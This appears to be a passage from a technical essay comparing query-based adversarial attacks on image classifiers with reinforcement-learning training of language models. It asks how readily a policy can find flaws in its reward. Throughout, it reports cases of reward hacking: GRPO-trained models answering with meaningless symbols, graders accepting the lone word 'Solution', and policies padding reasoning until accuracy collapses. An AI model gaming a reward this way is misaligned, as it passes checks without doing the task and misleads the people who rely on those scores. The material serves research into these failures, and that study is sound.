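Random scaling and the misleading rules do not change the predicted label, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a decision-based attack. ADBA, the label-only attack from the previous section, succeeded on 99.3% of pictures for an undefended ResNet-50. Square Attack, with the same limits on queries and changes, succeeded on 48.5% against the widest random scaling. The two experiments may have used different network weights, but the gap is large enough to suggest that corrupted scores can be worse than no scores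 for an attacker who relies on them. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge that their defenses do not stop decision-based attacks.

Noise that changes the label affects these attacks. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) replaced 5% of the labels a digit classifier returned with random wrong ones. HopSkipJump's median distance from the original picture, divided by the square root of the number of pixels, rose from 0.006 to 0.022. Its binary search is fragile because it takes about 15 queries on pictures this small, so about half of the searches receive at least one wrong label at this noise level.

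PopSkipJump replaces this step with a search that tracks the probability of each possible boundary position and estimates the noise level as it goes. It then calculates how many labels the gradient estimate needs. If a fraction p of the labels flip, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels, or 1.2 times as many at 5% noise, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. With 5% noise, PopSkipJump kept its median distance at 0.006 using about a third more queries than HopSkipJump. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that several randomized defenses gave almost no extra protection against it, although an attack could take a million queries at high noise levels.

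### Noise in a reward

Random noise makes a search need more queries and can stall one that does not average, while a misleading score can stop a search that relies on it. Errors in a reward usually act like random noise. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that return 1 or 0 and sometimes make mistakes. It defines J as the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A grader that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. The paper's model of GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same question, predicts that noise mainly slows learning when J is above zero, stalls it at zero, and makes the policy worse below zero. Experiments on Python programming tasks showed the same change of direction at zero.

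If the grader flips a fraction p of its verdicts, J is 1 − 2p, the same factor as in PopSkipJump. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on programming problems and, with probability p, reversed the test results for a problem's whole group of answers. Training without noise raised the average test score from 0.487 to 0.890. The score was within one point of this with up to 20% noise and about two points lower at 30%, but it dropped substantially at 40% and above. The differences at 20% and 30% are smaller than the uncertainty, and the data are consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points at 20%.

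That experiment drew new noise each time a question came up, so the errors could average out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a much worse result with incorrect training labels, which stay the same whenever a question returns, so extra rollouts cannot average out the errors. When half the labels were wrong, GRPO did clearly worse than with clean data, and five modified algorithms did no better. On competition mathematics, accuracy showed signs of collapse after 400 steps.

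The Dashed Line Defense uses distortions chosen to trap a search, but neither kind of reward model error is designed to hide adversarial inputs from a policy. If a reward model consistently overrates a certain kind of bad answer, repeated rollouts give the policy a dependable signal toward it. Random noise would make that signal harder to follow, but it would also obscure the signal toward good answers.

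## How a scalar reward becomes a change in weights

A reward is a single number, so it doesn't show which of a policy's weights should change. The training program gets the direction of the change from the policy itself, by computing how each weight affects the probability of an output.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a policy with weights θ gives output y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the reward. The average reward on this prompt is

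J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over every possible output. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the reward that a given output earns, so

∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x).

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because it has a term for every possible text. But the identity behind the NES attack, ∇p = p∇log p, turns it into an average over outputs that the policy samples:

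∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)].

The trainer samples some outputs, multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by that output's reward, and averages the results. This calculation doesn't use the gradient of the reward function, so the reward can come from a person, a compiler or anything else that returns a number. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest method of this kind.

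A policy with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose it picks answer A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is currently 0.2, and otherwise picks answer B. The slope of A's log-probability is 1 − p = 0.8, and the slope of B's is −p = −0.2. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the policy gradient is

0.2 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 × (−0.2) = 0.16.

Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the gradient at 0.16, because A is still better than B by the same amount, but it makes the estimates from single rollouts very noisy. A rollout that produces A gives an estimate of 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, and one that produces B gives 10 × (−0.2) = −2. If the trainer first subtracts the average reward, 10.2, called the baseline, the estimates become 0.64 and 0.04. They still average 0.16, and the trainer needs only 1/324 as many rollouts for the same accuracy. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the estimate,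 because the probabilities always add up to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero.

### The NES attack as policy training

Consider a policy whose output is a picture. It always faces the same situation, and its only weights are the pixel values x. To produce an output, it adds normal noise to each of them, which gives z = x + σδ. As in the derivation of the NES attack, the gradient of the log of z's probability density is δ/σ. With the classifier's score S as the reward, the policy gradient is

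(1/σ) E[S(x + σδ) δ].

The NES attack estimates this same formula, so it is policy-gradient training for a policy that has only one situation to deal with. Once the attack succeeds, the attacker keeps the picture and no longer needs the policy. For the next photograph, the attacker has to train a new policy from scratch.

The attack's method also came from research on training policies. Ilyas and colleagues took their version of NES, including the paired samples, from a 2017 paper by Tim Salimans and colleagues that proposed evolution strategies as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

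HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, fits the same pattern, with a reward of +1 when the label stays wrong and −1 when the original label returns. It subtracts the average reward, which Chen and colleagues call a baseline, as in reinforcement learning. They prove that this reduces the variance when the average is more than roughly 1/√B from zero, where B is the number of directions. The first round uses 100 directions, so the threshold is roughly 0.1. HopSkipJump draws directions of a fixed length, while NES draws normal noise, which has almost the same length every time in 150,528 dimensions.

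A bare label is enough for this kind of estimate because the formula never differentiates the reward. Moving a picture slightly usually leaves its label unchanged but changes the share of its noisy copies that get a particular label. Ilyas and colleagues built a label-only attack on this fact. For each candidate picture, they queried many noisy copies, used the results as a substitute score, and estimated that score's gradient. The attack reached a chosen label on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries, about 230 times as many as when the scores were available. The same reasoning applies to a policy trained with a grader that returns 1 or 0. Each reward is one of two values, but the average reward changes smoothly with the weights, provided that the policy's samples sometimes earn each value.

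### From one picture to a language model

An attacker adjusts separate pixel values for each picture, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so its training gradient is an average over prompts. A change that raises the reward on one prompt and lowers it on another partly cancels out, while the contributions to a change that helps on many prompts add up. Training can also use a single prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes such runs lasting 1,000 to 2,000 steps, depending on the model. An attack would stop at its first success, but the aim of these runs was to find weights that are useful on other problems.

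The policy's own derivatives also matter more when the policy is a neural network. In the one-picture policy they are trivial, because raising a weight by 0.01 raises one pixel value by 0.01. Each weight in a network affects the output in a more complicated way, but backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients, finds these effects exactly. The trainer only has to discover by trial how the reward depends on the output.

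Long outputs make that harder. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its T tokens, and

∇log π_θ(y | x) = Σ ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is the text before it. One reward multiplies every term in this sum. Suppose that an answer has 1,000 tokens, that only one of them decides whether it is right, and that the terms have similar sizes. The other 999 terms average to zero over many rollouts, but in a single rollout their sum is typically √999, or about 32, times as long as the useful term. It takes about 1,000 rollouts to average them down to the same size, and twice as many if the answer is twice as long. Length thus plays a part here similar to the number of pixels in an attack on a classifier.

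In games and robotics, chance adds more noise. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) points out that a trainer usually cannot try two actions from exactly the same state, because a second run may not reach that state again. This rules out the paired comparisons that make the NES attack efficient. Text generation doesn't have this problem, since a trainer can restart a model from the same half-written answer as often as needed.

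### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. It also clips the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move far from the policy that produced the rollouts.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and replaces each reward rᵢ with

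Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

GRPO weights every token in an answer by that answer's Aᵢ in the policy gradient, and it limits the probability ratios as PPO does. The table gives worked examples for groups of four answers. The last row has three ordinary answers and one that scores as highly as the gibberish in the graduate-student example.

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Normalized rewards |
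|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | No update |
| 36.5, 19, 18, 17 | 22.6 | 8.0 | +1.73, −0.45, −0.58, −0.70 |

The gibberish gets the same weight as a lone correct answer in the first row. In a group of G answers, no normalized reward can exceed √(G − 1), so a score of 3,650 would have almost the same effect as 36.5. GRPO therefore doesn't reinforce answers with extreme scores more strongly than those with moderately high ones. But a single exploit in a group gives all the ordinary answers negative weights, including the best of them.

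Even such a noisy estimate can produce large gains. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO raised its accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format, not on the individual reasoning steps.

The run also had a loose KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow changes to the policy but did not keep it near the original model.

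### Exploring in outputs or in weights

Policy-gradient methods sample random outputs and use the policy's derivatives to work out how to change the weights. In evolution strategies (ES), the trainer instead makes several copies of the policy, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and measures their rewards. The trainer then moves the original weights toward the noise that scored best. The NES attack applies the same method to pixel values instead of weights.

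Vemula and colleagues use a simple prediction task to explain when it helps to explore in outputs. A linear model predicts one number, θ·s, from a list s of b features, and the trainer then receives only the squared error. Exploring by changing the weights means testing b directions, whereas exploring by slightly raising or lowering the prediction leaves only one unknown, the slope of the error with respect to the prediction. Multiplying this slope by s, which the trainer already has, gives the gradient for all b weights. Vemula and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds are then enough to bring the average error within ε of that of the best fixed weights. Their bound for exploring in weights is b²/ε⁴.

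For tasks with many steps, they bound the number of samples that each approach needs to reach a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most ε:

- exploring in weights: d²/ε³
- exploring in outputs: p²H⁴/ε⁴

Here d is the number of weights, p is the number of values in one action, and H is the number of steps in an episode. If the rewards have no noise, the bound for weights improves to d²/ε². The bound for outputs does not depend on d, because backpropagation converts the gradient for the outputs into a gradient for the weights, but it grows steeply with H.

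Their experiments are consistent with this division. In one task, a network with 21,840 weights labeled handwritten digits and received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With only ten possible answers and one-step episodes, REINFORCE learned faster than a method that explored in weights. On two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, exploring in actions worked better for short episodes, while exploring in weights worked much better for long ones, up to the 200 steps they tested. However, the robots' linear policies had very few weights. Swimmer's policy has 8 inputs and 2 outputs, so it needs only 16.

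A language model has billions of weights and can produce answers thousands of tokens long, so it is in the unfavorable range for both methods. With three billion weights, d² is about 10¹⁹, and with 1,000 tokens, H⁴ is 10¹². The bounds give a number of samples that is always enough, but a particular problem may need far fewer, so these figures don't rule out training. The bounds also assume smooth functions and continuous actions, while tokens are discrete. Still, the bounds help explain why most researchers expected ES to fail on large models.

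### Evolution strategies on large models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it anyway, on models with up to 14 billion weights. With the settings of their main test, each iteration works as follows:

1. The trainer makes 30 copies of the model and adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of each copy.
2. Every copy answers the training problems, always choosing the most probable next token. Differences in reward then come only from the differences in weights.
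3. The trainer normalizes the 30 rewards as GRPO does, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. The trainer averages the 30 sets of noise, each multiplied by its normalized reward, and adds 0.0005 times the result to the original weights.

The procedure never computes a gradient. It can also recreate each set of noise from a random seed, which saves a lot of memory. Earlier work with evolution strategies (ES) had used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million weights.

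The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Training Qwen-2.5-3B with ES for 500 iterations on 200 problems raised its accuracy on new problems from 10.0% to 60.5%. In an early version of the comparison, the best GRPO result for this model was 32.5%. The February 2026 version adds a better implementation of GRPO, which reached 37.8%, and a variant called Dr. GRPO, which reached 43.8%. ES had the highest accuracy on all seven models tested. It used the same settings for every model, while Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and their first GRPO implementation separately for each one.

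*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same ES code with a different implementation of GRPO. The table shows accuracy on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues' GRPO column uses the best result from any GRPO variant, and Abdi and colleagues report peak accuracy during training.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, Qiu | ES, Qiu | GRPO, Abdi | ES, Abdi |
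|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On Llama-3.2-1B, the two groups got similar results from ES, but GRPO did more than twice as well in the second study as in the first. Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO beat ES in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. The claim that ES beats reinforcement learning depends heavily on how well the researchers set up GRPO. The evidence that ES works at all at this scale is much stronger, since both groups saw large gains from it.

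Thirty rewards per iteration can be enough to train three billion weights, which is surprising because the gradient estimate is so poor. By the √(N/d) formula from the linear classifier, an estimate from 30 random directions has a cosine of 0.0001 with the true gradient. But if the reward were linear in the weights, each iteration would still raise it by 0.0005/0.001, or half, of the standard deviation of the copies' rewards, however many weights there were. The update would also move the weights about 10,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it, but this would do no harm as long as the reward was flat in those directions. Real rewards are not linear, so the actual gain is smaller. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that a small population is enough because fine-tuning a language model may depend on relatively few independent directions. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026),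 in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models needed even smaller populations.

The changes in the weights look as we would expect from this account. Qiu and colleagues found that after Countdown training, the sizes of the changes in most models were close to those of a random walk. Abdi and colleagues found that after 500 iterations, the total change from ES was about 1,000 times as large as that from GRPO. GRPO had left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES had changed nearly all of them.

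Researchers disagree about whether the sideways movement is harmless. Abdi and colleagues kept training Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown after its accuracy stopped improving at around 200 iterations. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, continued to fall and ended about 10% below its best value, while the GRPO model's score stayed stable. They blame the large, dense weight changes. Ba and colleagues found that the largest weight changes, a small share of the total, accounted for the gains, and that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings. They attribute the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples, so their data fit either explanation.

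Ba and colleagues also compared how varied the trained models' answers were. GRPO gave larger average gains when a model had one try at each problem, but ES did better on average when the model had 16 or 32 tries and needed only one correct answer. Models trained with GRPO on easy mathematics problems did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already work, which makes its later rollouts less varied and narrows its search.

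In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues produced reward hacking by training Qwen-2.5-7B to be concise on just two prompts, one of which was "Solve: 3 + 5 =". The reward depended only on the number of characters in an answer and was highest when it matched the number in the reference answer. With a KL penalty of zero or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to answer with short strings of meaningless symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. ES reached similar rewards without a KL penalty and did not hack the reward in the runs they report.

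Their explanation is that ES maximizes the average reward of many perturbed copies, so a hack is reinforced only if it still works after random changes to the weights. That is plausible for fragile exploits. But an exploit that works across a wide region of weights would survive those changes, and one reward with two training prompts is too little evidence that such exploits are rare. The GRPO result is also less impressive as a search than it may seem, because any single character received full reward on the arithmetic prompt.

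### Query budgets and training budgets

A comparison of query counts has to separate the number a search uses on one picture or prompt from the total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. The run went through its question set 1.6 times, so the set had about 208,000 questions, and each received 26 rollouts on average. The figures for Qiu and colleagues assume that every iteration used all the training prompts.

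| Search | Evaluations per picture or prompt | Evaluations in the whole search |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack on ResNet-50, any wrong label | 11 (median) | 11 |
| NES attack, a chosen label, using scores | 11,550 (median) | 11,550 |
| HopSkipJump, using labels | up to 25,000 | up to 25,000 |
| NES attack, a chosen label, using labels | 2.7 million (median) | 2.7 million |
| GRPO for conciseness, 2 prompts | 30,000 | 60,000 |
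| ES on Countdown, 200 problems | 15,000 | 3 million |
| GRPO for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 208,000 questions | 26 (average) | 5.3 million |

The two columns are the same for attacks because each picture gets its own search, but they can differ greatly for a policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26 rollouts per question are about half the number of queries the NES attack uses for one gradient estimate, but its total is about 460 times that attack's median.

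The relevant column depends on the flaw in the reward. If each prompt needs its own exploit, as each photograph needs its own noise pattern, the policy gets about 26 tries per prompt, too few for most of the attacks in the table. If one exploit raises the reward on many prompts, the rollouts for all of them help to find and reinforce it. One example is the one-word answer "Solution", which graders accepted for questions from many subjects. Large training runs are therefore poorly suited to finding exploits specific to one prompt, but they have plenty of rollouts to find those that work on many.

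DeepSeek tried to avoid using a large training budget on a flawed reward. It graded reasoning tasks with fixed rules because it had found that policies hack neural reward models during large-scale training. When it later trained DeepSeek-R1, a more general model, it used reward models for human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. At 512 rollouts per step, that is at most about 205,000 rollouts, some of which were for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek kept this phase short because it found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

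## How much information one number per attempt carries

Large training runs use millions of rollouts, but each rollout ends in a single number. Critics of reinforcement learning argue that this number carries too little information for a model to learn much from it. If they are right, it might also carry too little for a policy to find the flaws in its reward.

The unit of information is the bit. An outcome that had probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries ten. If a rollout passes with probability p and otherwise fails, its result carries on average

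H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

This average, called the entropy, is never more than one bit, whether the rollout is ten tokens long or a million.

### The case that the signal is too thin

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared learning from one number per attempt with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict each next token of existing text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail rollout of 10,000 tokens yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guessed that a rollout might need a million tokens, which would yield less than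 a millionth of a bit per token.

Rollouts carry even less information when success is rare, because a nearly certain failure carries almost none. The table compares this with showing the model a correct answer, which carries log₂(1/p) bits. The last column gives the share of GRPO groups with mixed results, the only groups that lead to an update.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts per bit | Bits in a correct answer | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
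|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nearly all |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 679 | 13.3 | 0.16% |

At a success rate of 0.01%, a correct answer carries about 9,000 times as much information as a rollout, but someone has to supply that answer. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that the advantage disappears if the trainer has to find the answer by sampling. Finding one takes about 10,000 rollouts, which together carry about 15 bits.

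These figures help explain why reinforcement learning works on language models only after pretraining. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, a model that started from scratch would spend nearly all its training at success rates so low that a rollout carries almost no information.

One objection is that a policy gradient has an entry for every weight, so an update might seem to carry far more than one bit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by John Schulman, answers this with a short proof. The update from one rollout is

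G = A ∇log π_θ(y | x),

where A is the reward minus the baseline. Anyone who has the policy and the sampled output can compute ∇log π_θ without knowing the reward, so A is the only part that depends on the reward function. A calculation can't add information about something beyond what its inputs contain. G therefore carries no more information about the reward function than A does, which is at most one bit for a pass-or-fail reward and log₂ B bits for a reward with B possible levels.

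Sampling several answers to one question yields less than one bit per answer if only one final answer can be right. *sft v rl* shows that if a group of sampled answers contains M different final answers, either one of the M is right or none is, which leaves M + 1 possibilities. A group of 16 therefore carries at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits. Thinking Machines counted one bit per rollout for the DeepSeek-R1-Zero training run, or 5.3 million bits in total, but the run's 332,800 groups could carry at most 1.4 million bits about which answers were right.

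These limits do not apply to every form of reinforcement learning. Grading each token pass or fail could provide up to one bit per token. A graded score, such as one from a reward model, carries more information than a single pass or fail, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

### How small the change in the weights can be

If training takes in so little information, a small change to the weights should be able to hold it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this. LoRA freezes each of the model's weight matrices W, adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, and trains only B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full training adjusts 16.8 million weights and a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

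Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. Rank-1 adapters reached the same accuracy as full training when each used a suitable learning rate. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind on datasets too large for them to store. Thinking Machines predicted this difference by comparing the information in the training signal with the adapter's capacity. One reinforcement-learning run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which provides at most about 320,000 bits if each answer provides one bit. The rank-1 adapter has 3 million weights, and earlier research had found that networks can store about two bits per weight, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits.

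*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which builds the change to each matrix from fixed random matrices and trains only how much of each to use. The whole model can share the same few trained numbers. With 13 of them (26 bytes, or 208 bits), GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with the same 13 numbers and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match GRPO.

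Some of that gain may have little to do with reasoning, because the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in another of their comparisons. Their harder tests give better evidence. Training 13 numbers raised the average score across six sets of mathematics problems from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full training raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. They found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that training may mostly change the style of the answers, for example by making them longer.

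Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separated learning a skill from storing it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a large adapter, then trained a second copy with a tiny adapter to imitate the first, and rounded the tiny adapter's numbers to five levels. This adapter took up only a few thousand bits, yet the second copy kept 84% to 97% of the first one's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Training the tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning worked less well, which suggests that a change this small can still be hard to find.

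An adapter this small can't store separate answers to the roughly 450,000 questions in the mathematics set. Zhu and colleagues use this to prove that most of the gain must carry over to new questions of the same kind. The accuracy they guarantee is 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's. The proof works for any reward, so if a compressed policy exploited a flawed grader on nearly all its training questions, the exploit would have to work on most new ones too.

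But the success of small adapters doesn't prove that the reward carries few bits. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Gernitis, tested the connection by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with three rewards. One graded only the final answer, one graded every step, and one compared every token with a larger model's predictions. If the number of bits determined the necessary rank, the denser rewards should have needed larger adapters, but rank 1 matched full training with all three.

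Gernitis concludes that the bit count does not determine how large an adapter must be. The evidence is fairly weak, because the test used only 100 problems and could have missed differences of several points. Each run was also short, with 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about a million weights, so at two bits per weight even the densest reward may not have filled its capacity.

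### Few bits, all of them about the task

One reply is that the bit count is right but doesn't make reinforcement learning weak, because every bit of a reward concerns success. Pretraining supplies many more bits, but most of them concern the exact wording of text unrelated to the task. If a model knows 1,024 ways to approach a kind of problem and only one works, ten bits are enough to identify it. A written solution of 1,000 tokens may carry a thousand bits or more, but most of them describe the author's phrasing, which a model trained to imitate the solution also has to learn.

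On this view, a reward can greatly change a pretrained model's performance because the model already has the necessary abilities and needs only a small, precise adjustment. A reward could not teach a model language from scratch, which takes far more bits. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has directly measured how many of the bits in either kind of training help with a task. Morris and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their results, that whatever makes an answer succeed correlates with high reward over many samples, while irrelevant details vary and cancel out.

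Their comparison at 13 trained numbers supports the hypothesis but does not rule out other explanations, because the supervised runs used solutions the model had not written, while GRPO used the model's own answers. They acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own outputs.

In the final-answer runs by Gernitis, a small number of bits was enough to raise accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%. Each run used 400 groups of four answers, which by the group formula carry at most 929 bits about which answers were right. Before training, the model had solved 53.5% of problems when it had four tries at each, so the reward mostly made it more likely to give answers it could already produce, as the hypothesis predicts.

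Ord also allows that knowing whether an attempt succeeded may be more useful to a model than most of what it reads. He guesses that the shortage of bits limits how widely a model improves rather than how good it becomes at the tasks in its training.

### Counting the bits in an attack

The same count applies to adversarial inputs. An attacker who wants any wrong label, and sees only labels, learns from each query whether the label has changed, which is at most one bit, as with a pass-or-fail rollout. ADBA's successful attacks on ResNet-50 took a median of 273 queries, so half of them used at most 273 bits. HopSkipJump fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on about 70% of pictures within 1,000 queries, under a tighter limit on the change. Square Attack receives scores but uses each one only to check whether the attack has succeeded, improved or done neither, which is at most 1.6 bits. Its median of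 11 queries on ResNet-50 is therefore less than 18 bits.

These totals are tiny compared with the number of possible changes. For a 224-by-224 picture, Chen's RayS attack searches among 2^150,528 directions, so specifying one takes 150,528 bits. But a great many of those directions fool the classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to find a particular one. According to Liu and colleagues, an attack succeeds more than 70% of the time if it gets the signs right for only the largest 20% to 30% of the slopes.

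Searching large blocks before small ones saves still more queries. ADBA, like RayS, starts with halves of the picture. Its median attack uses enough queries for 70 to 80 comparisons, which takes it down to blocks of about a hundredth of the picture, so it can succeed without choosing a direction for individual pixels.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a lower limit by counting in this way. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples. It asks q yes-or-no questions about the classifier and then has to commit to one rule for altering pictures. The answers can come back in at most 2^q different patterns, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that any single rule works on at most a fraction P of the classifiers that training might have produced.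 The attacker's chance of success is then at most 2^q P, so succeeding with probability 1 − κ requires

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

If the best fixed rule fools one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. The number actually needed may be much higher, since the proof does not show how to find the right queries.

The limit can also be large. Głuch and Urbanke apply it to a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of training examples, because the classifier's mistakes in one region give almost no information about its mistakes elsewhere.

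A reward can have flaws specific to one question or flaws shared by many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26 rollouts per question carried at most 26 bits about a flaw specific to that question, while ADBA's median attack on one picture took 273 queries. A shared flaw can take far less information to exploit, because the policy has to learn it only once. For example, picking the word "Solution" out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits.

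Bit counts alone therefore don't rule out exploits. A few hundred bits can be enough to find one, and a large training run supplies hundreds of thousands. A limit on bits strict enough to rule out every exploit would also rule out the gains that policies make on real tasks.

A policy may still never find the exploit, because its rewards carry almost no information about outputs it almost never samples. The policy must also store what it learns in weights shared by all prompts.

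Storage need not be a serious obstacle. In the Gernitis experiments that rewarded every step, a reward model scored how plausible each line of reasoning looked without seeing the right answer, and the training program added up the scores. The policies learned to write more and more lines until they reached the length limit without giving an answer. Even with rank-1 adapters, accuracy peaked at about 48% and fell to zero after 960 to 1,280 rollouts. These policies received a score for every line instead of one number per attempt. Adding up the scores made the updates unusually large, which Gernitis describes as the first cause of the collapse.

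## Training image generators with and without the reward's gradient

Image generators allow a nearly direct test of how much the reward's gradient matters, because gradients can pass back through pixels but not through sampled tokens. With the same generator and reward model, a trainer can either use only the scores or pass the reward model's gradient back into the generator.

Most of these experiments use diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps, following a text prompt, until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in many of the studies below, works on a compressed version of the picture made up of 16,384 numbers. A decoder then turns these numbers into pixels.

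### Two ways to use the same reward

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action and gives one reward at the end:

1. The generator makes 256 pictures from a list of prompts. At each step t, the network computes an average next picture, μ_t, and the sampler adds fresh normal noise, σ_tδ_t.
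2. The reward function scores each finished picture.
3. The trainer turns each score into a normalized reward A for its prompt, much as GRPO does.
4. The trainer uses the policy gradient to make the steps behind high-scoring pictures more likely, and clips the changes as PPO does.

Because the noise is normal, the policy gradient from one picture takes a simple form:

A Σ (1/σ_t) (∂μ_t/∂θ)ᵀ δ_t.

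Like the NES attack, this method multiplies random noise by the score it led to. It then uses the network's own derivatives, ∂μ_t/∂θ, to convert the result into changes in the weights θ.

Direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), from Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, uses the gradient instead:

1. The generator makes a picture x₀, adding no noise after the starting grid.
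2. The reward model scores the picture, and a backward pass computes the slope of the score with respect to every number in it.
3. The backward pass continues through the decoder and the denoising steps to the weights.
4. The trainer moves the weights along the resulting gradient.

In symbols, the gradient is

∇_θ r(x₀) = (∂x₀/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓr(x₀).

The last factor is exactly what a white-box attacker would compute.

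The formula behind the NES attack uses only the scores to recover the average slope of a smooth score over noisy copies of a picture. The same can be done for a whole chain of denoising steps. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) points out that training with the reward's gradient and training without it estimate the same gradient if the sampling noise is the same, and differ in their variance and in what each sample requires. Withholding the reward's gradient therefore makes each estimate noisier, so training needs more rollouts, but it doesn't, on average, steer training away from an exploit.

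### What the gradient saves

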